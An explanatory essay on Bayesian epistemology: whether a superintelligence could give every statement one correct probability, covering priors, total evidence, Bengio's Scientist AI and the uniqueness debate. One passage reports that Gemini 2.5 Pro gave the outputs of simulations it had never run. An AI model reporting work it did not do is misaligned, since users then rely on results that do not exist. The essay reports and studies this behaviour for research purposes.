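# Could a superintelligence give every statement one correct probability by conditioning on all the evidence?

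## What the claim says and the probability theory behind it

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how a reasoner's degrees of belief should fit together and how they should change with new evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 essay contains the core ideas. A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain.

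Suppose a superintelligence, an artificial reasoner far better than any human, used Bayes's rule to update its credences on everything people have recorded and everything observable in nature. Perhaps each statement would then have one correct probability, and every other reasoner of the same quality would arrive at the same one.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design close to this, called Scientist AI. Its central part takes a statement in ordinary language and estimates how probable it is, given a fixed body of data. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio named this target as the main difference from how existing models learn. The motive is safety, since a pure predictor need not have goals of its own. But designers have to specify things that the informal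 idea leaves vague, such as which data to include and what probabilities the system starts with before it receives them.

### Credences and Bayes's rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* (Hanti Lin, 2022) states the two norms that the claim mainly relies on. The first, coherence, applies to credences at a single time. Given a list of possibilities of which exactly one holds, each must have a credence of at least 0, and the credences must sum to 1. A statement's credence is then the total credence of the possibilities in which it is true. The second norm, conditioning, governs how credences change. When the reasoner learns E, it sets the credence of every possibility incompatible with E to 0 and multiplies the others by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. The credences before the evidence are the prior, and the credences after it are the posterior.

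Suppose a scholar has a credence of 0.01 that a certain author wrote an unsigned manuscript. A test of style gives a match for 90% of that author's writings and 5% of other people's. Before the test, the scholar's 0.01 splits into 0.009 for "the author, and a match" and 0.001 for "the author, and no match". The remaining 0.99 splits into 0.0495 with a match and 0.9405 without one. When the test gives a match, the scholar sets the two no-match possibilities to zero and divides 0.009 and 0.0495 by their sum, 0.0585. The posterior for the author is then about 0.15.

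Bayes's rule packs these steps into one line, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. Dividing this line by the matching line for "not H" cancels P(E) and leaves a form that is easier to use:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The odds are the credence in H divided by the credence in not-H. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if not-H is true. In the manuscript case, this is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. The scholar's prior of 1% gives odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 18 gives 18 to 99, which is the same 15%. A second scholar who accepts the same figures for the test but starts at 10% has prior odds of 1 to 9, which become 18 to 9, or about 67%.

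So one scholar still thinks the attribution is probably wrong, and the other thinks it is probably right. They saw the same result, agreed on its weight and made no arithmetic errors. The gap between them has widened from 9 percentage points to about 51, but their odds still differ by a factor of 11, because conditioning preserves the ratios between the possibilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. A second, independent match would take the scholars to about 77% and 97%, so they can come to agree in practice if enough evidence points the same way. A prior of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever the test showed.

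Meacham (2013) concludes in *Impermissive Bayesianism* that, for any reasoner who always conditions, the initial prior and the evidence together determine every later credence. Today's credences come from yesterday's credences and the evidence that arrived in between, and yesterday's came about the same way, back to the initial prior.

### Why coherence does not choose a prior

The standard arguments for coherence might seem to settle the prior too. Some of these arguments use bets. In Lin's example, an agent has a credence of 0.75 in a statement A and 0.30 in its negation, so it will pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if A is true and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if A is false. The agent spends $105 on the two bets and gets back $100 whether A is true or false. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued for coherence using sets of bets that guarantee a loss, called Dutch Books, and later philosophers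 extended the argument to conditioning.

Some Bayesians prefer an argument from accuracy, because a sure loss of money looks more like a practical fault than a fault of belief. In this argument, a true statement has the value 1 and a false one has the value 0, and the penalty for each credence is the square of its distance from that value. Credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A then have a total penalty of 0.1525 if A is true and 1.0525 if A is false. The coherent pair 0.725 and 0.275 has slightly lower penalties, 0.15125 and 1.05125. For any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty whichever statements are true.

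Neither argument rules out either scholar's prior. Credences of 1% and 99% sum to 1, as do 10% and 90%, so no set of bets guarantees either scholar a loss, and no other pair of credences is more accurate than theirs both if the author wrote the manuscript and if somebody else did. The first scholar's prior was closer to the truth if somebody else wrote it, and the second's was closer if the author did, but the scholars are still trying to find out who wrote it.

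Coherence does not require a reasoner to learn from experience. Suppose two coherent reasoners each condition on having seen one hundred ravens, all black. The first began with equal credence in every possible sequence of black and non-black ravens. Its credence that the next raven will be black is still 1/2, because half of the sequences that begin with a hundred black ravens continue with another black one. The second began with equal credence in every possible proportion of black ravens, and its credence that the next will be black is now 101/102. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Rudolf Carnap's 1955 work for priors of the first sort, which never generalize from data. Philosophers call the search for norms beyond coherence the problem of the priors, and Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, still counts it among the main problems for Bayesianism.

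### What "the single most precise probability" can mean

People who expect a superintelligence to find the single most precise probability of a statement may mean any of three things. The first is that the evidence makes only one credence rational, a thesis called uniqueness, which many philosophers reject. The second is that the credence is a sharp number, such as 0.37, where others would allow an imprecise credence that covers a range. The third is that the credence rests on the most evidence.

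One of these properties can hold without the others. The two scholars have sharp credences, and they could still disagree after reading every document bearing on the manuscript. A body of evidence might make exactly one state of belief rational, and that state might be a range of probabilities. More evidence can also move a credence further from the truth. The author's genuine writings fail the test one time in ten. If the manuscript had been genuine and failed, the second scholar's credence would rightly have fallen from 10% to about 1%.

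A credence also differs from a truth value. The author either wrote the manuscript or did not, and a credence of 15% does not measure how true the attribution is. A credence is also different from a physical chance, which belongs to a process in the world, like the chance that a carbon-14 atom will decay within twenty years. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and a reasoner finds the two equally credible. The reasoner's credence in heads is then 0.5, although the coin's chance cannot be 0.5. After one toss lands heads, the credence in heads on the next toss rises to 0.52, but the coin's chance has not changed. Most Bayesians hold that a reasoner who knows the chance, and has no better information about the outcome, should adopt it as a credence. This gives clear answers for dice and coins, but there is no known chance to adopt for the authorship of a manuscript.

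Calibration, by contrast, is a property of a long record of credences. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated. So is a better-informed forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of the mornings and 10% on the rest, if it rains at those rates. The two disagree every morning, so calibration alone cannot determine the correct probability for a single statement.

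### The ideal reasoner and the superintelligence

Bayesian norms describe an ideal reasoner, an imagined agent with no limit on computation. Its credences are perfectly coherent and exact to infinitely many digits. It is also logically omniscient. A logical truth holds in every possibility, and the credences of all the possibilities sum to 1, so the ideal reasoner gives it a credence of 1, however long the proof.

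A superintelligence has finite hardware. Listing a separate credence for every combination of 300 yes-or-no statements would take 2^300 entries, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real systems use shortcuts, which can introduce errors. A superintelligence can therefore be mistaken about what its own prior and evidence imply, unlike the ideal reasoner.

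Bengio and colleagues mark this gap in their notation, writing P* for the unknown true probabilities that govern the world and the data it yields, Pₙ for the exact posterior after n observations, and Q for the machine's estimate of that posterior. A user sees only something derived from Q. More computation can bring Q closer to Pₙ, but it can't bring Pₙ closer to P*, and Bengio and colleagues say that the exact posterior can itself be mistaken if the data are too few or the prior is bad. An earlier account of the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), illustrates why even Pₙ is hard to estimate. The probability of wet grass given rain is easy to compute, but the probability of rain given wet grass is harder because the calculation has to include sprinklers, dew and every other cause of wet grass.

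Machines already do this well on small problems. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compares language models' answers with the exact posterior in invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the prior and all the relevant probabilities. Models that had to answer immediately gave answers far from those of Bayes's rule after a few experiments, while recent models that could reason first came very close. In a harder version, where no formula gives the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run. When given a programming tool, it ran them and approximated the posterior well. That model is well behind today's best, so the arithmetic is no longer much of an obstacle for problems of this size.

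More importantly for the claim, Filbry and colleagues supplied the experiment's prior themselves, because a rational posterior is well defined only relative to a prior. They also found that when they asked models about logically related events in separate conversations, the answers were incoherent in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in thirty for another model, Gemma. A system whose credences shift from one conversation to the next does not yet assign a single probability to a statement.

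### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for one correct probability per statement, and for a machine that could report it, needs five premises:

1. There is a definite body of total evidence.
2. Either rationality requires one particular prior, or the evidence removes the effect of the prior.
3. The posterior covers every statement.
4. The posterior gives each statement a sharp number.
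5. A real machine can compute that number, or approximate it.

If rationality requires one prior, the first two premises and Meacham's observation yield a single posterior. If rationality allows more than one prior, the evidence has to bring the different posteriors together, which the two scholars' single test did not do. The third and fourth premises extend the result to all statements and rule out ranges of probabilities. The fifth extends it from the ideal reasoner to a superintelligence.

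A person can reject one premise and keep the others. Someone who rejects only the fifth thinks that every statement has a correct probability, but that machines may never find it. Someone who rejects only the second can accept that machines will condition flawlessly and still expect two machines with different priors to give different answers.

Scientist AI satisfies several of these premises by design. Its designers choose the prior, and they suggest a broad one that favors causal models with short descriptions. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio described the target as the posterior "assuming somebody gives us a fairly uninformed flat prior". The system accepts only statements that are true or false, so "Red is the best color" must be rephrased as a report of someone's preference. Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that the system would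 converge on moral truth. Its answers are numbers with a fixed number of binary digits, and the formal results about their accuracy hold in the limit of ever more data and computation. The evidence is a fixed dataset, and someone has to decide what counts as an observation. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations go in as facts, while most human writing goes in only as a record that somebody said it.

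## What it takes to condition on all available evidence

The argument first assumes that there is a definite body of total evidence. The world's libraries, sensor logs and laboratory records are definite enough as a collection of files, but a reasoner can't condition on the files alone. It needs a statement E that it is certain of, and it needs to know how probable E is under each hypothesis. To get these from the files, a person or program has to decide what each file is evidence of and how it came to exist.

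### The requirement of total evidence

The requirement of total evidence tells a reasoner to condition on everything it has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes this requirement in its rule of conditioning, where E has to state all of the new evidence. The scholar who began with a credence of 10% that a certain author wrote the manuscript moved to 67% after finding that the style matched. If the scholar has also found a watermark from a paper mill that opened after the author died, the probability of authorship given the match alone is still 67%, but the scholar's credence should now be close to zero.

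Deduction does not require using all the available evidence. A valid argument stays valid whatever premises one adds, so a mathematician can prove a theorem from three axioms and ignore the rest. In *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes treats this difference as a reason to be suspicious of the requirement. He also doubts Carnap's picture of an explicit list of all the evidence, since many working methods for estimating the parameters of random processes leave out part of the data to keep the calculation manageable. A superintelligence could handle far more data than a statistician, but still only a limited amount.

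In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz defends the rule using a proof by the statistician I. J. Good. Good showed that a reasoner who can look at a piece of evidence without using any resources expects to do at least as well after looking as before. The manuscript example illustrates this if the penalty is the squared distance between a credence and the truth. Before the style test, the scholar's credence of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.09. After the test, the expected penalty is about 0.04, mostly because the likely result, no match, would lower the credence to about 1%, where the expected penalty is small. But the scholar calculates both averages from the same prior, so someone who thinks that prior is badly wrong has no reason to expect the same improvement.

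### Evidence as knowledge

The requirement does not define evidence. Dormandy (2012), in *Rationality*, lists what evidence is among the basic questions that Bayesianism leaves open, and compares the theory to a house with a foundation and a frame but no walls or plumbing.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds the influential view that a person's evidence is exactly what that person knows. *Evidence and Inference* reaches the same view by considering the purpose of evidence. If that purpose is to support inferences that add to our knowledge, then only what we already know can be evidence. Many philosophers still find the view implausible.

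On Williamson's view, evidence is what one knows, and nobody can know a falsehood, so all evidence is true. A false sentence in an encyclopedia is nobody's evidence, although the fact that the encyclopedia contains it may be. If a faulty thermometer shows 21 degrees in a room that is at 18, and a machine conditions on the room's being at 21, it has conditioned on something outside its evidence and may have no way of noticing. Williamson also argues that people can know something even when it is almost certain, on their own evidence, that they do not know it. A reasoner's total evidence could therefore be definite while the reasoner remained unsure what was in it.

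The body of evidence is different under other definitions. Dormandy counts any experience that gives a reason for belief as a source of evidence. Some Bayesians follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in allowing uncertain evidence. Suppose the scholar reads the result of the style test from a smudged printout and is 80% confident that it shows a match. Jeffrey's rule averages the two possible posteriors, 0.8 × 67% + 0.2 × 1%, and gives about 54%. The rule takes the 80% as an input and doesn't determine how confident the scholar should be in a reading from a smudged printout.

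Counting pieces of evidence requires deciding how finely to distinguish their contents. Williamson (2025), in *The Content of Legal Evidence*, argues that the boundary between old and new evidence depends on this decision. Suppose a court knows that the man in the grey hat left at nine, and then hears that the defendant left at nine. If the defendant is the man in the hat, this is the same fact about the same person by a coarse standard, but new evidence by a finer one, and a jury would certainly treat it as new.

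None of this refutes the first premise, because a designer can give the machine a definite dataset by choosing a definition, a date and an archive. But two designers who both accept Bayes's rule can choose differently, and the rule does not determine which choice is right.

### How a fact came to light

Even when a statement is true, certain and precisely worded, it does not by itself determine how strongly it supports a hypothesis. A well-known puzzle about a family with two children illustrates this. Assume that boys and girls are equally likely and that the two births are independent. A reasoner learns that at least one of the children is a girl and wants to know the probability that both are.

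The answer depends on how the reasoner learned that at least one child is a girl. In one version, the reasoner asks a parent "Is at least one of them a girl?" and the parent truthfully says yes. In the other, the parent picks one of the children at random and mentions that this child is a girl. The last two columns give the probability of each statement for each kind of family.

| Older and younger child | Prior | Parent says yes to the question | Parent picks a child and reports a girl |
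|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, girl | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Girl, boy | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Boy, girl | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Boy, boy | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Posterior for two girls** | | **1/3** | **1/2** |

In both versions the reasoner becomes certain that at least one child is a girl. The numbers differ because a parent with a boy and a girl always answers yes to the question, but mentions the girl only half the time when picking a child at random.

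More generally, let q be the probability that a parent with one boy and one girl gives the report about a girl. The posterior for two girls is then 1 / (1 + 2q). If q is 0, because the parent always mentions a boy when there is one, the report makes it certain that both children are girls. A reasoner that does not know the procedure has to divide its credence among the possible procedures. With equal credence in the two versions above, q averages 3/4 and the posterior is 40%.

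Scientific records raise the same problem with higher stakes. Suppose a drug trial is positive 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it does not. If the company publishes every trial, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. Now suppose the company runs up to twenty trials, stops at the first positive one, and publishes only that one. The published paper could be word for word the same, but the company would get a positive result about 64% of the time with a useless drug and almost always with a good one, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6.

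A defender of the first premise can reply that total evidence includes how a fact came to light, so the reasoner never has to condition on the statement alone. The reasoner should indeed take this into account, but often nobody recorded it. For example, a database of trials omits the ones that were never reported. The reasoner then needs a probability for each way the database could have come about, and those probabilities have to depend partly on the reasoner's prior.

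### Reports as evidence

Most of what people have recorded is text, and much of that text consists of claims. If a machine entered every sentence as a fact, it would soon hold both a statement and its negation. That combination has a prior probability of zero, so Bayes's rule would require dividing by zero. The machine could discard one statement, but the other would then have a credence of 1, which no later evidence could lower. Entering "this source said X" avoids both problems, because two sources can contradict each other while both records are true.

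How strongly a source supports a claim depends on how reliable it is and whether it is independent of other sources. Suppose a catalogue would attribute a manuscript to a particular author with probability 0.8 if that author wrote it and 0.1 if not. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the attribution raises a reasoner's credence from 10% to 47%. If a second, equally reliable catalogue agrees and its compilers worked independently, the credence rises to 88%. If they copied the first catalogue, it stays at 47%. A reasoner who beforehand considers copying and independence equally likely ends up at 59%. For the same reason, a million web pages that repeat a claim may support it hardly more than one page does.

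A reasoner can't fully assess a source's reliability before using it, because it judges sources partly by whether they say plausible things. Suppose a reasoner is 80% confident that a source is reliable, meaning that the source asserts X exactly when X is true. Otherwise, the source is careless and asserts X half the time, whether or not X is true. The source then asserts X. If the reasoner's credence in X was 50%, it rises to 90%, and its credence that the source is reliable stays at 80%. If its credence in X was 1%, it rises to about 8%, and its credence that the source is reliable falls to about 7%.

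Two reasoners can start with the same trust in a source, condition correctly on the same record, and still differ greatly in how much they trust it afterwards, because their priors include different models of how sources behave. A track record helps to narrow the gap. If measurements have confirmed a hundred of the source's claims, both reasoners will probably trust it on similar claims. They may still disagree about whether its accuracy on boiling points carries over to the motives of politicians, where far fewer claims can be checked. Evidence therefore corrects a reasoner's model of sources well in some areas and poorly in others.

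### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for a machine of this kind, and it deals with both selection and testimony. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* introduced it in 2025 as a world model that generates theories to explain the data, combined with an inference machine that answers questions. The training objective has a single best solution.

The formal paper of 2026 by Bengio and colleagues defines that solution. It starts with a countable set of statements in natural language, mathematics or code. Each statement names a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" names a variable of this sort. "Hello!" does not, but a report that a certain person said "Hello!" does. An observation is a statement that the data show to be true, and the dataset Dₙ is a sequence of n observations. The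 target is

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

where P₀ is the prior and the dot stands for any statement, or combination of statements, that a user might ask about. Once the prior and the dataset are fixed, this formula gives one answer to each question, provided that the prior did not rule out the data or the conditions in the question.

Bengio and colleagues also include a selection variable for each observation, to record which statement the data collection process selected. The machine conditions on both the statement's selection and its truth. In the puzzle about the children, conditioning only on the truth of "at least one is a girl" gives 1/3. Conditioning on the selection as well can give 1/2 or another value, depending on how the prior models the parent's behavior. This is the right event to condition on, but it requires a lot of detail in the prior, which has to assign probabilities to the ways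 in which every item could have entered the dataset.

The dataset separates facts from communication acts, which record that a named agent said something at a particular place and time. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would record only that the society published this claim on its website in 2025. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, meaning one that nobody has observed directly. Its posterior probability should be negligible because it conflicts with most of the other data.

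A neural network called the Predictor estimates the posterior. It can answer a question immediately, or it can first use a second component, the Explainer, which generates latent statements that might be relevant. For a mathematical conjecture, a useful latent statement might be a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates how probable these statements are, and the system averages the Predictor's answers over several sets of them.

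When someone in the data has claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its suggestions. Without this rule, the system could become good at predicting what people write without estimating whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues expect true-or-false facts about the world to be central to the system's explanations. One fact about a chemical compound can account for many papers, data sheets and translations, which is simpler than explaining each text separately.

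They list this expectation as an assumption and support it by arguing informally that states of the world generally cause people's beliefs. The argument is strong for claims about compounds that many laboratories have measured. It is weaker for a story that hundreds of books took from one chronicle, because "they all copied the chronicle" explains the books as simply as the story being true does.

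### What the designers concede

In this design, the total evidence is the dataset Dₙ, so the first premise has a clear meaning. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on how people build the dataset and choose the prior.

Bengio and colleagues call the step that turns raw sources into records contextualization, and they specify requirements for it but no finished algorithm. The boundary between facts and claims is hard to draw even in their own examples. They list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, although astronomers inferred it from many measurements. That choice is harmless, but an observation has a posterior probability of 1, so a theory wrongly entered as a fact could not be corrected within that dataset. They expect rare errors of this sort and recommend checks on data quality and more cautious answers where safety is at stake.

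Measurements can also go wrong in a way that data cannot reveal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare two theories about a variable meant to track harm. Under one theory, the variable equals 1 when harm has occurred; under the other, it equals 1 when the monitoring system has recorded harm. As long as the monitoring works, the theories predict the same data. Every observation then has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, so their relative odds stay at the prior value.

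The prior can also leave out the truth. The formal results of 2026 require at least one of the machine's possible models of the world to be correct and to have a prior probability above zero. The 2024 paper shows what can happen otherwise, with an example that fits the coin from the previous section. A reasoner is sure that the coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal credence in each, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If a fair coin is flipped forever, heads will at some point lead by any given number, and so will tails. When heads are 20 ahead, the odds for 0.6 are more than 3,000 to 1, and when tails are 20 ahead, the odds for 0.4 are just as high. The reasoner will keep switching forever between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other.

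To avoid excluding the truth, Bengio and colleagues suggest a broad prior that gives some probability to every causal model their language can express, which they argue includes every known scientific model. This makes it much less likely that the prior excludes the truth, but the true model may still start with a very small probability and need a great deal of data to become more probable than its rivals.

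The necessary data may not exist. The accuracy results assume that, in the long run, the dataset contains as much information about underlying causes as all observable facts could provide. Real datasets are finite, and the theorems don't establish whether a given one contains enough information to recognize a particular hazard. People's intentions and private thoughts are never observed directly, so the machine can only infer them. The analysis also excludes cases where somebody selects the data to steer the posterior.

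Bengio and colleagues also assume that enough training brings the Predictor close to Pₙ on users' questions, and they leave measuring the error for a given amount of computing power to future work. Even a well-trained Predictor could be overconfident on a few unusual questions.

### Language models as Bayesian updaters

The formal paper contains no experiments. *From Prompts to Posteriors*, by Filbry and colleagues, provides some evidence about how well existing systems can condition. Its main task, ProteinWorld, is to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments. The experiments measure hidden attributes, and each class of protein has its own probability distribution over them. Filbry and colleagues generated five worlds and made each of the eight classes the right answer once per world. This gave 40 runs, each with up to six experiments.

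After each experiment, the model reported a probability for every class. Filbry and colleagues compared these with the output of an oracle, a program that applies Bayes's rule to the same prior and results. Their measure of the difference is zero when the two agree and large when the model gives almost no probability to a class that is still plausible by the oracle's calculation.

One of their examples has four classes, all equally probable at the start, and a single measurement of −1.4657. The probability density at that value is about 0.354 for a class called Xylocorein, 0.012 for one called Nebulase, and close to zero for the other two. The oracle divides 0.354 by the sum of the four densities, which gives Xylocorein a posterior probability of 0.967. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 when it had to answer immediately and 0.967 when it could reason first.

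This pattern held more widely. Without reasoning, the stronger models often found the most probable class but gave it too much or too little probability, and the weaker ones did little better than chance. By the end of a run, each model gave the right answer, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than did an oracle that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched that oracle throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes, and the models often spent thousands of words rechecking an answer that was already correct.

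The attributes depend on one another in the harder version of ProteinWorld, where Gemini 2.5 Pro invented the results of a simulation. The table gives the posteriors, rounded to the nearest percent, for an example with four classes and two experiments. Gemini first used reasoning alone, was then told not to simulate, and finally had a tool for running code.

| Protein class | Oracle | Reasoning alone | Told not to simulate | With code |
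|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

When it could use code, the model wrote a program that drew a million random samples for each class. When told not to simulate, it assigned zero probability to two classes whose combined probability should have been 42%. Conditioning on more evidence could never raise either class's probability above zero.

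### What the tests supplied

ProteinWorld supplies nearly everything that a superintelligence conditioning on all the evidence would have to find for itself. The prompt lists every hypothesis, the prior and the distributions from which the likelihoods follow. The results always come from the stated experiments, so the model never has to account for lying sources or withheld results. Filbry and colleagues note that in practice the prior could come from the existing literature. To get it from there, a machine would first need a model of which papers to trust and which studies went unpublished.

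Their other task, Twenty Questions, gives the model less information. The model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and it draws up its own list of candidates. The procedure gives the candidates equal prior probability, and the model estimates the likelihood of each answer for each animal. The oracle uses these same estimates, so the comparison measures only whether the model is consistent with itself. A model that confidently classified whales as fish could still get a perfect score. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

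Filbry and colleagues also had to depart from Bayes's rule in the game. No model can list every animal at the start, and a missing animal has a probability of zero, which conditioning cannot raise. They therefore let the model add new candidates after each answer. Scientists do something similar when they think of a new theory, but conditioning has no step for adding hypotheses, so an ideal reasoner would need every hypothesis in its prior from the start.

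A third set of questions concerned real events, such as elections, wars and share prices, and gave the models no prior or likelihoods. Asked in separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% probability that conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and a 10% probability that the death toll would reach four figures. It gave a 60% probability to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, and 80% to Russia controlling at least 75%. Stronger models may well avoid such contradictions. Filbry and colleagues could check these answers for consistency, but without a specified prior they had no exact posterior to compare them with.

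## Whether one body of evidence allows only one rational probability

Two machines given the same dataset, with the same record of how each item got into it, would still need a prior to assign a probability to anything. If rationality required one particular prior, both machines would have to start from it and would reach the same answers. Philosophers discuss this possibility in the debate about uniqueness, the thesis that a body of total evidence makes exactly one credence in each statement rational. Permissivism is the denial of uniqueness.

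In *Belief and Evidence*, Schultheis (2018) introduces the debate with two jurors, Matt and Abby, who review the same evidence separately. Matt becomes confident that the defendant is innocent, and Abby that the defendant is guilty. One of them is wrong, and if uniqueness is true, at least one is also less than fully rational. A permissivist can hold that both responded rationally.

### Uniqueness as a thesis about priors

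Forrester (2023), in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, uses functions to contrast uniqueness with permissivism. According to uniqueness, rationality works like a function that takes a body of evidence and a statement and returns one attitude. Permissivism holds that at least one such pair allows two or more rational attitudes. Permissivists can still accept that many pairs allow only one. For example, evidence that logically entails a statement requires a credence of 1 in that statement.

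It matters whether the thesis is about the evidence or about the people who have it. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, point out that evidence might support a statement to degree 0.7 exactly, while a person with a credence of 0.69 still counts as rational because people can't weigh testimony that finely. An ideal reasoner can, so if the evidence supports one exact credence, the ideal reasoner should have it.

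For Bayesians, the question is how many initial priors are rational, since conditioning determines every later probability. Meacham distinguishes three positions. Extreme permissivists accept every coherent prior, moderate permissivists accept more than one but not all, and impermissive Bayesians accept only one. The table applies these positions to the unsigned manuscript, where a match of style has a likelihood ratio of 18. The priors in the first two rows are only examples.

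| Position | Rational priors for the author | Rational credences after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Impermissive | 5% | 49% |
| Moderately permissive | 1% to 10% | 15% to 67% |
| Extremely permissive | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

Willard-Kyle (2016), in *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?*, uses "extreme" in a second sense, for the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally hold contradictory beliefs. Many of Meacham's moderate permissivists would also accept that view.

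Extreme permissivism in Meacham's sense is hard to defend. On this view, a reasoner can see a hundred black ravens, learn nothing about the color of the next one, and still be rational. Meacham thinks known chances are enough to refute the view, since many coherent priors conflict with the rule that a reasoner's credence should match a known chance.

But it is much easier to reject a bad prior than to identify the best one. Titelbaum and Kopec quote Suppes's example of someone who had bought grapes at a store fifteen times and never got rotten ones. Suppes would call a prior of 2/3 for rotten grapes unreasonable, but he would not say which prior was optimal. The serious dispute is therefore between uniqueness and moderate permissivism.

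### The case for permissivism

Permissivists often start from disagreements among experts. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) uses Gideon Rosen's example of paleontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. It seems wrong to call most of them irrational. Alvin Goldman has observed that two people rarely share all their evidence, since they have lived different lives. Schoenfield replies that the evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers that all paleontologists can read. If knowing the layout of Ohio grocery stores counted as relevant evidence, it would be hard to explain why anyone should trust a paleontologist over a philosopher about dinosaurs.

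That is a good reply for paleontologists, but we can't infer much about ideal reasoners from the example. Human experts get tired, forget things and make mistakes, so they could easily disagree even if the evidence supported only one credence.

Schoenfield's other argument applies to ideal reasoners too. Uniqueness implies that, given a person's evidence, exactly one real number is the rational credence that more than three hundred elephants exist. General principles such as "infer to the best explanation" do not yield that number, and Schoenfield thinks Carnap's attempt to find principles that would do so failed. Defenders of uniqueness then have to accept an enormous number of brute facts, which have no further explanation. Schoenfield (2019) adds in *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality* that they are generally willing to accept this, granting that nothing may explain why a credence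 of 0.232 is rational and 0.233 is not.

The problem is most obvious before any evidence arrives. Meacham imagines a newly created agent with no evidence and asks how confident it should be that several thousand chickens are nearby. Neither 0.1 nor 0.7 seems rationally required.

Titelbaum and Kopec explain permissive cases by saying that evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to a prior, except where logic alone settles the matter. This also answers the philosopher Roger White's 2005 argument that the same evidence cannot support both a suspect's guilt and innocence. Meacham illustrates the answer with a red light on a machine. When the light comes on, someone who thinks it signals a working machine should become more confident that the machine is working, while someone who thinks it signals a fault should become less confident. The same evidence can therefore support opposite conclusions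 relative to different priors, though not relative to the same prior. Insisting that only one of these priors is rational would assume uniqueness.

Kelly also rejects uniqueness in *Evidence Can Be Permissive*, drawing on William James's view that belief has two goals, to believe truths and to avoid errors. Horowitz notes in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* that these goals conflict, because someone who believed everything would miss no truths, and someone who believed nothing would make no errors. If people can rationally weigh the goals differently, they might rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

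This argument works better for belief than for credence. Suppose two jurors each gain 1 point for a true belief, but the first loses 3 points for a false one and the second loses 9. The first should believe only what is more than 75% probable, and the second only what is more than 90% probable. If both have a credence of 80% in the defendant's guilt, the first believes it and the second suspends judgment. To produce different credences, their goals would have to change how strongly each juror responds to evidence, and for a Bayesian that means changing the prior.

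### White's argument from arbitrariness

White's best-known argument for uniqueness compares weighing evidence with taking a pill that produces a belief. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If permissivism is true, the evidence in some trials makes it rational to conclude that the defendant is guilty and also rational to conclude the opposite.
2. In such a trial, a juror who weighs the evidence is no more likely to reach the truth than one who takes a pill that produces either conclusion.
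3. Weighing the evidence is a better way to reach the truth than taking a pill.

Schoenfield (2014) denies the second step of this argument against permissivism. She holds that people form beliefs according to epistemic standards, which are ways of responding to evidence that they expect to lead to the truth. A Bayesian's standards are their prior. Several sets of standards may be rational, but a person who has one set does not regard the conclusions of the others as equally good.

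For example, the two manuscript scholars have credences of 15% and 67% after the match. If the penalty for a credence is its squared distance from the truth, the first scholar expects a penalty of about 0.13 from keeping 15%, 0.39 from switching to 67%, and 0.26 from taking a pill that picks one of the two at random. The second scholar likewise expects a lower penalty from keeping 67%. Meacham adds that no Bayesian can approve of switching at will, since changing a credence without new evidence violates conditioning.

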